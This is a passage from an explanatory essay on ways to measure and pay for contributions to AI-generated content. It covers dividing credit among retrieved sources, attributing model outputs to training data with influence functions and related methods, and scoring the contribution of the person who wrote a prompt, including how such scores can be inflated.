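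These tests show whether MaxShapley finds the right sources and ranks them correctly, but a payment scheme also needs the right amounts. Two methods can rank three sources in the same order while one pays them 40, 35 and 25 cents and the other pays them 90, 9 and 1.

### Searching for underpaid coalitions

The least core needs a different shortcut, because it depends on the most underpaid coalition and not on an average. Harris and colleagues build up a list of coalitions that matter:

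1. Start with a few coalitions and estimate the value of each.
2. Find the division that makes the largest shortfall among those coalitions as small as possible.
3. Search for a coalition that this division underpays by more than that shortfall.
4. Add it to the list and solve again, stopping when the search finds nothing.

For the all-or-nothing article about damp walls, the list might start with the three single pages. None is worth anything alone, so the most equal division pays each page 33 cents. The search then finds that A and C could earn a dollar together but receive only 67 cents. Adding this pair to the list requires that they receive the whole dollar, so A and C get 50 cents each and B gets nothing. B and C are now 50 cents short. Once they are added too, C receives the whole dollar and no coalition is short. A search that missed the pair B and C would have paid A 50 cents and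 B nothing, although the two pages are interchangeable.

The search can test coalitions at random or use a language model to pick out those that look underpaid. Random testing has a guarantee, but it is loose at the scale of the experiments. By the formula Harris and colleagues prove, checking 64 coalitions a round for up to 64 rounds gives 95% confidence that at most about 11% of randomly drawn coalitions fall short by more than the least core allows.

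They tested the method on questions with 10 or 32 documents each, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to answer from each coalition and grade the answer as right or wrong. Some questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark that labels documents as gold (enough to answer the question alone), evidence (useful in combination) or negative (irrelevant or distracting). The labels proved unreliable, since only 64% of the gold documents led the model to the right answer. So they also had a model write synthetic questions for which every gold document was sufficient.

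The sampling baseline, which Yan and Procaccia proposed for training data, computes the value of 4,096 random coalitions and then solves once. The table gives results for 32 documents and shows the shortfall as a fraction of the sum.

| Method | Model calls per question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling baseline | 8,192 | 0.64 on BrowseComp-Plus, 0.48 on synthetic questions |
| Repeated search, random coalitions | About 2,200 on BrowseComp-Plus | 0.64 on BrowseComp-Plus, 0.47 on synthetic questions |
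| Repeated search, coalitions proposed by a model | 64 to 145 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| One prompt asking a model for the division | 1 | Within about 20% of the baseline on BrowseComp-Plus, 10% on synthetic questions |

A shortfall of 0.64 can occur even when the search succeeds. If two separate groups of documents could each answer the question, one of them must receive half the sum or less, so the shortfall is at least 0.5. With three such groups, it is at least 0.67.

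The single prompt did surprisingly well, matching the baseline exactly on some questions. On others it was much worse, with a shortfall of 0.90 against the baseline's 0.67 in one case, and the platform cannot tell which kind of question it has without further calls. With only 10 documents, it is possible to check every coalition. In one such example, repeated search reached the best possible shortfall of 0.5 in 30 to 60 calls, while the single prompt's division had a shortfall of 0.82.

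The methods that use little computation and those that use a lot also make opposite mistakes about which documents to pay. The sampling baseline paid 72% of the negative documents something and left only 3.6% of the gold documents unpaid. When a model proposed the coalitions, at most 2% of the negative documents received anything, but up to 47% of the gold documents received nothing. Choosing the most equal division paid some gold documents that would otherwise have received nothing, but it also paid more negative ones.

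Some of the unpaid gold documents on BrowseComp-Plus may have deserved nothing, since many of them failed to answer the question. But if a document does answer the question alone, paying it nothing underpays it by the full amount, the largest shortfall possible. The shortfalls in the table can understate this, because Harris and colleagues measure them on random coalitions and ignore the worst 1%. A random coalition drawn from 32 documents has about 16 members, so the sample almost never includes the unpaid document by itself.

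### When the judge is wrong

Patel and colleagues give an example of a judge's error. A model answered a question about the writer Connie May Fowler twice, once from four relevant sources and once with an irrelevant fifth source added. Both times it correctly identified her as a memoirist and named the same two memoirs. The judge gave the first answer 0.3 and the second 1.0, so the irrelevant source appeared to add 0.7 of value.

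The judge returned the same two scores on each of ten runs, so the common remedy of averaging repeated scores would not have helped. Averaging reduces random variation but not a consistent reaction to wording. Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute 53% of the variance in their results to writing the summaries and 47% to judging them, and they average four scores to reduce the variance from judging. MaxShapley avoids comparing whole answers, but its scores still depend on the order of the sources. In one test, putting the relevant sources first raised its agreement with the human labels by 0.12, so Patel and colleagues shuffle the sources before each call.

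A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Some systems compress pages before the answering model reads them, and the compressed text may support a claim that the original page does not. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls the resulting false credit "attribution laundering". Its test for this uses the same model to find the supporting passages and to score them, so the scoring could repeat a mistake made in finding them.

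Harris and colleagues prove a bound on how much a judge's errors can change the least core's shortfall. If a coalition is drawn at random in any way that gives every source the same chance, p, of being included, it receives p dollars on average, because the payments add up to a dollar. If its average value is more than p, some coalition must be short by at least the difference. The least core's shortfall equals the largest difference that any such draw can produce. Replacing the true values with the judge's scores changes the average value by no more than the judge's average error under the same draw. The estimated shortfall is therefore wrong by at most the largest average error the judge can have under any such draw.

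The worst draw may concentrate on very few coalitions. In an example adapted from theirs, 16 pages are all needed to answer a question, and 16 other pages are useless. The judge's only mistake is to accept an answer based on all 16 useless pages. It misjudges one coalition in 65,537, so a check of 4,096 random coalitions would most likely find no errors. The true shortfall is zero, because the platform can pay the whole dollar to the useful pages. But the judge accepts an answer from either set of 16, as if each could earn the dollar alone, so the estimated shortfall is one half and the useless pages together receive 50 cents. The bound allows an error of exactly this size, because a coin toss between the two sets gives every page an equal chance and picks the misjudged set half the time.

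The judge's scores don't distinguish between the 32 pages, so the Shapley value also assigns 50 cents to the useless ones. Before using a judge to set payments, a platform should test it on the small groups of sources that seem able to answer the question, as well as on random groups.

### What the model already knew

A model may answer correctly without any sources. In full enumeration, Patel and colleagues account for this by subtracting the score of the answer written without sources. Harris and colleagues instruct the model to ignore its own knowledge, but if it fails to do so even once, a group of useless pages can appear to be worth the entire sum. They also found it hard to write questions that require several documents together, because models can often guess the rest from partial information. They suggest that in such cases it may be reasonable to count only the value the sources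 add to the model's own knowledge.

The subtraction may leave the builder with nothing if the model had already learned his advice in training. MaxShapley would credit him in full because his post supports the answer, even if the model never used the post. A platform has to choose whether to pay sources for supporting an answer or for influencing it. If it pays for influence, a page's income can fall whenever the developer trains a new model on that page.

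*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring a website's presence in AI answers, recommends measuring retrieval, contribution and citation separately, because a page may have contributed to an answer through copies or the model's memory even if the search did not return it or the answer does not cite it.

### Citations and attention as cheaper signals

Using an answer's citations to decide which sources to pay would add almost no cost, but citations are poor evidence of which sources the model used. Mobius and colleagues point to a 2023 study of four AI search engines, in which the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes a 2025 audit of about 14,000 conversations that found a substantial gap, varying by model, between the pages models visited and the pages they cited.

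A platform that runs its own model can also obtain attention scores with little computation. These scores record how much weight the model gives to each part of its context, but *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found them unreliable as a sign of which evidence the model used.

Contributions can be measured more finely for credit than for payment. *TokenShapley* (2025) assigns Shapley values to individual tokens, so it can trace one number or name in an answer to its source. It improved accuracy by 11–23% on two benchmarks. This would help a platform put the builder's name beside the right sentence, but it does not measure how much the sentence was worth.

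### Pages that the search did not return

All these methods compare only the pages in the model's context. If removing the charity's guide makes the answer worse, the guide gets credit for the difference. But without the guide, the search engine might have returned another page that says the same thing.

Mobius and colleagues measured how often this could happen in news. They split articles from 1,375 publishers into single facts and comments, and merged those that said the same thing into one index. Of the facts and comments that answers cited, 86.2% came from only one publisher among the pages retrieved for the query. Across the full index, only 27.2% came from a single publisher, and the average cited item appeared in 22.4 publishers' articles.

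The choice between using only the retrieved pages and using the full index changes who gets paid. With only the retrieved pages, established news organisations received 53–54% of the money, whether the publishers of a fact shared its value equally or the first to publish it took it all. With the full index, they received 42% under equal sharing and 46–50% under the first-publisher rule. MaxShapley gives the same result as equal sharing when every support score is 0 or 1, so a platform that runs it on the retrieved pages alone would often give one page all the credit for a fact that many others also carried.

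A language model builds the index, so the index can split one fact into two or merge two into one. Many pages also carry a date but no time, which makes the first publisher hard to identify. One specialised website ranked 95th under equal sharing and 4th under the first-publisher rule. Mobius and colleagues attribute the jump to its timestamps, since they do not believe it reported the facts first. They also chose a heavily covered event, so the overlap between sources may be unusually large. They would still use answer-time methods to check that the model used what it cites.

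### Videos

The platform has to predict what a video featuring several celebrities would have earned with fewer of them. Harris and colleagues suggest training a predictor on how other videos performed, but their experiments cover only text.

The platform could test such a predictor by showing different versions to randomly chosen viewers. A video with five celebrities would require 31 versions, and viewers might share one version with people who were meant to see another. Without such a test, the platform can check the predictor only against videos it released, but the payments depend on versions it never released. Suppose a video is funny because two rival footballers sing a duet. A predictor trained mainly on videos of one person might credit each footballer with his usual audience, although few people would have watched either sing alone.

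## Measuring the contribution of training data

Suppose a model trained on a builder's post later writes an article on damp walls. The model does not store the post as text. Training adjusted billions of parameters slightly for each passage, so every parameter reflects a very large number of works. The developer can therefore remove the post's influence only by retraining the model without it.

Retraining the model without one contributor's post would cost about as much as the original training. The comparison between the two models would also be noisy, because two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models if they start from different random parameters or process the data in a different order. The developer would have to repeat both runs many times to measure the post's effect. Most division rules also require the values of many other coalitions.

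### The Shapley Royalty Share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed a payment rule that needs no estimate of revenue. A generative model assigns a probability to everything it could produce. They set the value of a coalition of training-data owners by asking how likely a model trained on the coalition's works would be to produce the item the user actually received, compared with a model that had only public-domain works:

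v(S) = log₂ (probability with the works of S ÷ probability with public-domain works only)

With a base-2 logarithm, the value is in bits, and each bit doubles the probability. Suppose two publishers, A and B, own all the copyrighted books about old houses in the training data. Adding only A's books makes the article 64 times as likely (6 bits), adding only B's makes it 4 times as likely (2 bits), and adding both makes it 1,024 times as likely (10 bits).

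If A joins first, A adds 6 bits and B adds 4. If B joins first, B adds 2 and A adds 8. Each owner's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, which is 7 for A and 3 for B. The Shapley Royalty Share divides each value by their sum, so A gets 70% of the money and B gets 30%. An owner whose Shapley value is negative receives nothing.

The logarithm has a large effect on the shares. If the platform used the probability ratios instead, the gains over the public-domain model would be 63 for A, 3 for B and 1,023 for both, and the shares would be 53% and 47%. Wang, Deng and colleagues chose the logarithm because developers train many of these models to maximise it, but that is a weaker reason to use it for dividing money than for training. They describe it as a stand-in for the revenue each coalition would have earned, which nobody knows. The logarithm also counts every word alike, so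 a book that shaped the article's phrasing can earn as much as one that supplied its facts.

### Paintings, logos and an unrelated brand

Wang, Deng and colleagues tested the rule by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of works. The owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt for paintings, and Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google for logos. Four owners form 15 non-empty coalitions, so each test needed 15 fine-tuned models. The painter or brand that the image resembled received the largest share. They also fine-tuned a small language model on five text collections and scored a medical abstract. A collection of medical abstracts had the highest Shapley value, full medical papers came close, and the proceedings of the European Parliament, much of them not in English, had a negative value.

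These results show that the rule finds the obvious owner, but not whether 70% is a better share for that owner than 50%, because nobody knows the correct share. The baseline for the images is also doubtful. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image model already trained on a huge collection of captioned web images that very likely included Van Gogh's paintings. Whatever the model had learned from those paintings counted as part of the baseline, so it earned the painter nothing.

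The oddest result came from logos for Coca-Cola and the delivery company DHL, neither of which was among the four owners. Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google would each have received about a quarter of the money. Wang, Deng and colleagues take this near-equal split as evidence that the rule avoids disproportionate payments.

It is unclear what those quarters would pay for. The four sets of logos may have taught the model something about logos in general, but the model had already seen many others. Dividing by the sum also hides how large the contributions were. If each owner added a hundredth of a bit, each would get 25 cents of the dollar, the same as if each had added five bits. For the language model, the same division would produce very unequal shares. On a set of school-style algebra problems, every collection except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value, so Wikipedia would collect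 nearly all the money for text it had barely influenced. A platform could pay data owners only when their total contribution reaches a minimum, and otherwise put the money into a general fund.

Wang, Deng and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners. With 20 owners there are more than a million coalitions, and a model trained from scratch uses data from far more than 20 owners. The methods below are meant to avoid the retraining.

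### Influence functions, TRAK and LoGra

An influence function estimates what would happen to the model's output if the developer retrained it without one work. It needs only the finished model and the training data:

1. Compute the gradient for the generated item, a list showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's loss on the item. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text.
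2. Compute the gradient for the training work in the same way.
3. Correct for the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters move. A parameter that much of the other data holds in place would barely shift if one work disappeared.
4. Multiply the three together. A large positive result means that removing the work should make the item less likely.

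influence = (gradient for the item) × (inverse of the Hessian) × (gradient for the work)

The formula extrapolates from the effect of giving one work slightly less weight to the effect of removing it completely. It also assumes that training continued until the loss was as low as it could go. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely train neural networks that far. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, so a method called EK-FAC approximates it layer by layer from much smaller matrices.

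TRAK compresses the gradients. As Shi, Song and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Copyright-Aware Incentive Scheme for Generative Art Models Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the developer trains several models on random subsets of the data and shrinks each gradient with a random projection, which replaces a very long list of numbers with a short one. The developer then treats each model as if its output were a simple weighted sum of those short lists, and averages the resulting scores over the models. The compression loses information, and the projection needs so much memory that TRAK could not run on models with over a billion parameters when Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) tried it for *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*

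Their own method, LoGra, compresses gradients without first building them in full. In most layers, the gradient is a product of the layer's inputs and the error signals that come back through it during training, and LoGra shrinks both before multiplying them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this cuts the size of the projection matrix used for compression from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte. The developer stores the compressed gradients of all the training data once, then uses them to score each new item.

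EK-FAC would have needed 11,300 hours on one graphics chip to score 256 outputs of Meta's Llama 3 against a billion tokens of text. LoGra was about 6,500 times faster. Choe and colleagues quote about $4 an hour for renting such a chip. The right-hand column scales the cost up in proportion to Llama 3's full training set, which they say had 15 trillion tokens.

| Method | Cost of scoring one output against 1 billion tokens | Against 15 trillion tokens |
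|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | $177 | $2.6 million |
| LoGra | 3 cents | $410 |

LoGra's stored gradients take up 3.5 terabytes per billion tokens. At the storage price Choe and colleagues quote, keeping them for the full training set would cost about $14 million a year. A large developer could afford that, but it could not justify spending $410 to divide the few cents that a typical answer earns. It would have to score only a sample of answers, as it might for context sources. All these methods also need the model's parameters and the training data, so only the developer can run them, and it could skew the results.

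Shi and colleagues use a variant of TRAK to pay the owners of images in each round of a model's training. The variant replaces the loss used to train the model with a different one, because earlier research found that this improved attribution by 40%. Shi and colleagues also argue that contribution is the wrong basis for some payments. An openly licensed photograph may contribute a lot to a model without its owner losing anything, while a trademark may contribute little even though its owner is harmed when the model imitates it. They therefore add a separate score for copyright loss, which combines similarity in meaning and appearance, roughly following the tests that US courts use.

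### Scoring works during the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents In-Run Data Shapley, which scores each work while the developer trains the model. Training processes the data in batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each one. For every adjustment, the method estimates how the loss on a chosen item would have changed if the batch had contained only some of its works.

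Because each adjustment is small, the change in loss is close to a plain sum, with one term for each work in the batch. The Shapley value of a work is then just its own term, and no one has to try out coalitions. The additivity axiom allows the developer to add up the terms over the whole run:

score = sum, over the steps that used the work, of step size × (gradient for the work · gradient for the item)

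This approximation had an error of less than 10% at each step on GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, and added almost nothing to the training time. A more exact version had an error below 4% but took about twice as long as ordinary training. It also accounts for overlap, so similar works in a batch share the credit.

The main drawback is that the developer has to choose the items before training begins, when the article on damp walls does not exist yet. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* suggests saving copies of the model during training and computing approximate scores later. The developer could instead score all the works against a fixed set of sample questions and pay according to those scores, but an owner's income would then depend on who wrote the questions.

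Wang, Mittal and colleagues also tested whether the method could find the source of a text that shared only the source's topic. For a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band, for example, GPT-4 wrote a story about a violinist who discovers jazz. Among about 320,000 training passages, the original ranked 142nd on average by the more exact in-run scores, 292nd by influence functions and 20,917th by keyword search. They conclude that owners should be paid even when an output does not resemble their work. They may be right, but about 141 other passages scored higher than the original, and the ranking does not measure how much any passage contributed.

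The original method also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, in which each adjustment to the model is a sum of the works' gradients. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which rescales each adjustment according to past ones. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only about 0.11 between the original scores and the true contributions under Adam, though a second comparison gave 0.74. The paper's corrected method had a correlation above 0.99 and kept about 95% of normal training speed. A passage's score therefore depends partly on which optimiser the developer used.

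### Making the model forget the finished item

Diffusion models, which generate pictures and sound by gradually removing noise, come in many variants, and it can be hard to adapt influence functions to all of them. Researchers have therefore tried making the model forget the generated item and checking which training works it then handles worse. Researchers at Sony, a company with a large music business, suggest that such scores could guide how music royalties are distributed. In the version that Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) present in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, the procedure has three steps:

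1. Copy the model and train the copy to do badly on the generated item, while continuing to train it normally on the original data so that it keeps its other abilities.
2. Stop when the copy is almost as bad at the item as an untrained model would be.
3. Run both models on every training work, with the same noise each time, and credit the works whose loss rose most in proportion.

The approach assumes that influence works in both directions, so that if forgetting the song makes the model worse at modeling a recording, forgetting the recording would have made it worse at modeling the song. Earlier experiments found that the two effects are correlated, but Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that the recording caused the song. The method also requires a lot of computation. Each generated item needs its own unlearning run, and the last step uses 100 noise samples for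 each training work. With a training set of 50,000 small pictures, the altered model must be run 5 million times per generated picture. The Sony method clearly outperformed earlier ones on three sets of images, but Serrà and colleagues did not test it on music. They cite earlier work that adapted a simpler version to music on a large scale.

### Tests against real retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a version that uses 100 copies of GPT-2, each trained on a different random half of the data. For each copy, the sum of the attribution scores of the works it was trained on predicts how well it should do on a given text. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results.

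Choe and colleagues used this test and another in which they removed the top-scoring works and retrained the model, with up to 1,800 retrainings in all. LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods. But the models were small, and a test on random halves of the data measures accuracy over thousands of works together, so a method can score well and still be badly wrong about any one of them.

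Removing the top-scoring works and retraining the model is closer to what a payment scheme needs, but each generated item requires a new training run, so researchers do it sparingly. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tests only four generated texts this way.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents about made-up functions and rules, so the model could have learned those facts only from those documents. They then checked how many of the right documents each attribution method put at the top of its ranking. When one document stated each function's output, TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated it, TRAK found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When they added documents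 that imitated the form of the question but concerned something else, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the made-up facts.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the standard loss. The gradient for a word that the model predicts with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99% confidence counts for a fiftieth as much as one predicted with 50% confidence. A builder who taught the model a fact thoroughly would therefore get less credit than one who left it uncertain. The standard method also averages over a whole document, so a single important sentence in a long survey has little effect on the result.

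They removed the 1 − p factor from the loss and tested the change by retraining on a separate benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, the reduction rose from 30% to 46% when they also counted only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. These results suggest that a platform paying data owners by standard TRAK scores would have paid mostly the wrong ones.

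Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most direct test of training from scratch. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. This showed which abilities depended on those sentences. They then checked whether three kinds of influence function ranked the removed sentences highest.

The results were good for one grammatical pattern, which appeared in up to 86% of the top ten sentences, but poor for facts. For the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. With one of the better methods, two thirds of the sentences mentioned only one of the halves. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as datelines giving a city and a day, which appear thousands of times in a newspaper archive.

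Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence. Choe and colleagues found that without this scaling, outliers with unusually large gradients often ranked highest. Either method would pay works for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to unfair compensation.

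Removing the sentences that stated the facts reduced the Wikipedia model's accuracy on those facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model either learned most of what it knew from other sentences or guessed well. If it learned from other sentences, even perfect attribution would have to spread the credit for a fact about Paris very widely. Wührl and colleagues ask whether some knowledge needs attribution, since nobody expects a reference for "grass is green".

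*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods across several practical tasks and found that none was best at all of them, and that simpler baselines were sometimes a reasonable alternative. The retraining tests all used small models or small fine-tuning runs. Attribution may be easier or harder for larger models, but checking would require retraining a commercial model hundreds of times, which nobody can do.

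### Single works, whole catalogues and training noise

A single work may have almost no measurable effect on a model by the end of training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens. The models came in matched sets that differed only in one row of text in one early batch, which in some models contained a 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than those that had not, in all eight sets. By the end of training, about 9,300 steps later, the difference was no longer detectable.

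The evidence is stronger for the passage about an invented person than for the one about a real musician. For the invented person, the advantage after fifty steps was 0.039 on the loss scale, and the experiment could have detected a final difference as small as 0.025. For the musician, the early advantage was 0.044, but the experiment could only have detected a final difference of at least 0.079, so it would have missed the effect even if none of it had faded. Both passages also appeared only once, near the start of training, and a work that many sites copy and quote would have a larger lasting effect.

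Because the passage's effect fades, its score depends on which method the platform uses. In-Run Data Shapley credits a work at the training steps that used it, so the passage would keep its credit for the early improvement even though later training erased it. Removing the work and retraining would give it a score of about zero. The designers of a payment scheme have to decide whether to pay authors for any improvement their work made during training or only for improvement that remains in the final model.

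Retraining more times is not a practical way to measure small owners' contributions, because the noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of runs. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many runs, so Speck and Shepard would need 800 matched sets instead of eight. Wang, Deng and colleagues accept that the royalty for a very small source would be tiny and possibly noisy.

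A catalogue's contribution is easier to measure than a single work's. Suppose, for illustration, that retraining varies a score by one point from run to run and that each work adds a thousandth of a point. The effect of one work is too small to detect, but if the effects add up, removing 10,000 works at once lowers the score by ten points, ten times the run-to-run variation. Wang, Deng and colleagues treat each owner's whole collection as one contributor for this reason. Serrà and colleagues found, however, that size alone does not guarantee a visible effect. They removed a random 40% of the pictures and retrained image models from scratch, and the new models produced strikingly similar images from the same starting noise. The remaining 60% evidently contained most of what the models would have learned from the removed pictures. A catalogue of ordinary pictures could be equally replaceable,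 while a smaller one with an unusual style might not be.

Adding up the estimated scores of individual works is a less compute-intensive way to score a catalogue, but it cancels only random errors. If a method scores datelines too highly, a newspaper with a million of them will be overpaid however many works the platform adds together. How the scores are added can also introduce a bias. Shi and colleagues rescale each round's image scores so that the worst image gets zero and the best gets one, then add up each owner's scores. An owner with a thousand images that score 0.1 receives a total of 100, twice as much as an owner with fifty images that score 1.

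A publisher paid for its catalogue still has to divide the money among the people who made the works in it. It cannot base their shares on measured contributions, because the effects of individual works were too small to detect. It would have to use another rule, such as length, sales or an equal amount per work, and a freelancer whose feature taught the model about lime plaster could be paid the same as one whose feature taught it nothing.

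## Measuring the contribution of the person who wrote the prompt

Retraining a model without one person's post is too expensive for a developer, but a platform can easily run the finished model without a user's prompt. The prompt author's contribution therefore looks like the easiest to measure. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that measures it with two runs of the model.

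The surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so an unlikely text has a high surprisal. The score is the share of the article's surprisal that the prompt removes:

score = 1 − (surprisal with the prompt ÷ surprisal without it)

Suppose the article on damp walls has a surprisal of 100 units without the woman's prompt and 40 with it. The prompt removes 60 of the 100 units, so the score is 0.6. If she had pasted in a complete draft and asked for light polishing, the model could have predicted nearly every word, and the score would be close to 1. The Shapley Royalty Share uses the same kind of logarithm, with a publisher's catalogue in place of the prompt.

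### Polishing a draft and naming a subject

Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 items each of news articles, paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. They reduced each item to a summary, a title and, except for poems, a subject of a few words. Language models then either polished the full text or wrote a new one from the summary, the title or the subject. For news, the human input shrank from about 530 words to 78, 9 and 4. The scores generally fell in that order in all four domains for two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral.

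They also had three annotators judge which output contained more human contribution in each of 1,500 pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. The majority agreed with the score in 95.93% of pairs. However, the instructions defined human contribution as the information in the human input relative to the total information in the output, which is also how the score is defined. The annotators could therefore confirm that the score applies this definition correctly, but they were not asked whether the definition is a good one.

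The scores are also hard to interpret as shares of payment. When other researchers repeated the test on 30 news articles, a subject of about four words scored 0.49. Part of that score probably comes from the standard wording of the request, since an instruction to write a news article makes any news article more predictable. The score depends, too, on settings the person may not control. Xie and colleagues found that it fell when the model wrote a longer text from the same title, or when they raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random.

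### Copying a few random identifiers

Amin, Lu and Yin showed in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (October 2026) that a prompt author can raise the score without contributing anything. They added eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11" or a made-up measurement of 244.6 ms, to requests that gave only a title, and told the model to include them word for word. They tested this on 300 news items with seven models of 3.8 to 753 billion parameters, each of which scored its own articles.

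The identifiers raised the average score by 13 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1, a title and eight identifiers scored about 75, while a summary containing the article's key ideas scored about 71. Xie and colleagues had tested two other tricks, telling the model to choose rare words or to imitate human writing. These gave the model nothing to copy, and neither had much effect.

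Articles written from different prompts differ in many ways, so Amin and colleagues also ran a test that kept the text fixed. They added a line containing the eight identifiers to a finished article and scored it three times, changing only the prompt that the evaluating model saw. One prompt contained the same identifiers, one contained none, and one contained different identifiers of the same form. Showing the matching identifiers instead of none raised the scores of all 2,100 articles, and the average rose by 32 to 51 points. For Llama 3.1, it went from 0.17 to 0.68. Matching identifiers also scored 16 to 29 points higher than different ones, so a large part of the credit was for exact copying. A repeat with 600 scientific abstracts gave similar results.

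The gap was even larger for articles in which the model included the identifiers in the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's articles averaged 0.85 when the evaluator had the full prompt and 0.15 when it had the request without the identifiers. If a platform paid one dollar per point, an average article would earn its prompt author 85 cents or 15 cents, depending on which version the evaluator had. The developer might have the full record while an outside auditor has only what the user typed, so they would disagree about how much the prompt author contributed.

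### Why rare strings earn the credit

The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its parts. Amin and colleagues use this to rewrite the score as a weighted average:

score = sum, over the passages, of (passage's share of the total surprisal) × (passage's own score)

In their example, the body of an article has a surprisal of 400 units and a score of 0.40. A line of identifiers has a surprisal of 100 units and a score of 0.95, because the prompt makes it almost certain. Weighted by surprisal, the score for the whole is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, so the meaningless line raises the score by 0.11.

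The formula does not include length or importance. Fluent prose written by a model has a surprisal of about one unit per token, but a random code has several units per token. With Llama 3.1, eight identifiers accounted for about half the surprisal of an article of roughly 200 words.

The formula also shows that adding identifiers pulls the score towards the identifiers' own score, so it raises the score most when the prompt contributed least. The table gives average scores for 30 news articles written by Llama 3.1, before and after Amin and colleagues added the line of identifiers.

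| What the person supplied | Original article | Identifiers added, evaluator sees them in the prompt | Identifiers added, evaluator does not see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft to polish | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Summary | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Title | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Subject | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

The person did supply the identifiers, and in a laboratory protocol a sample number may be the most important thing on the page. Amin and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to tasks where the strings don't matter, such as news. But it makes the problem harder for a platform. If the woman reports that her north wall is 610 mm thick and that a plasterer quoted $3,480, those figures earn credit in the same way as random codes, but the figures deserve it. A filter that ignored unusual strings would remove both. The platform would need a judge to decide which details matter,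 and that judge would be prone to the same errors as judges that score context sources.

Xie and colleagues also have a version for cases where the prompt is missing. It estimates the least a person must have contributed by assuming that any plausible prompt would have left a fixed amount of surprisal per token. This version rewards rarity even more directly. Adding eight identifiers raised the estimate for all 300 articles, and the average rose from 0.36 to 0.68.

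### When the prompt may not be the person's own

Even a score that ignored meaningless strings would assume that the person who submitted the prompt wrote it. Suppose a user spent a weekend working out an argument about damp walls, typed it up and asked the model to turn it into an article. Or she could have asked a different chatbot for a detailed prompt on the subject and pasted in the reply. The platform could have the same prompt and article on record in both cases.

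If her true contribution is 0.6 in the first case and zero in the second, any method that uses only the transcript must still give both cases the same estimate. An estimate of 0.6 or zero is correct in one case and off by 0.6 in the other. The best estimate is 0.3, which is off by 0.3 in both. Amin and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst error is at least half the distance between the highest and lowest contributions that fit the evidence. A better language model doesn't remove this limit, because it can estimate which history is more common but can't identify which one happened.

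This is a worst case, and a platform might do well on average if nearly everyone writes their own prompts. But once detailed prompts earn money, people have a reason to get them from another model, just as they have a reason to use false names.

A good prompt from a chatbot is as useful as one from a homeowner if the platform is paying only for better articles. But if the payment is meant to reward the homeowner's knowledge or work, the platform has to find out where the prompt came from.

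### Recording the work as it happens

Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about a particular document need evidence of how someone made it, such as revision histories or authenticated logs. Programming teachers already collect such evidence. In *I never knew what Provena did*, Tran, Brown and Price (2026) studied a US university course that required students to install Provena, a code editor extension. Provena records keystrokes and edits, marks which passages the student typed and which they pasted, and lets an instructor replay how the program developed.

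Students quickly thought of getting around it by having an AI write the code and then retyping it by hand. Retyping leaves traces. In an earlier analysis of one project from the course, most of the students whose work instructors found highly suspicious had typed it, but in little active time and almost straight through. But someone paid for appearing to write could learn to add pauses and corrections.

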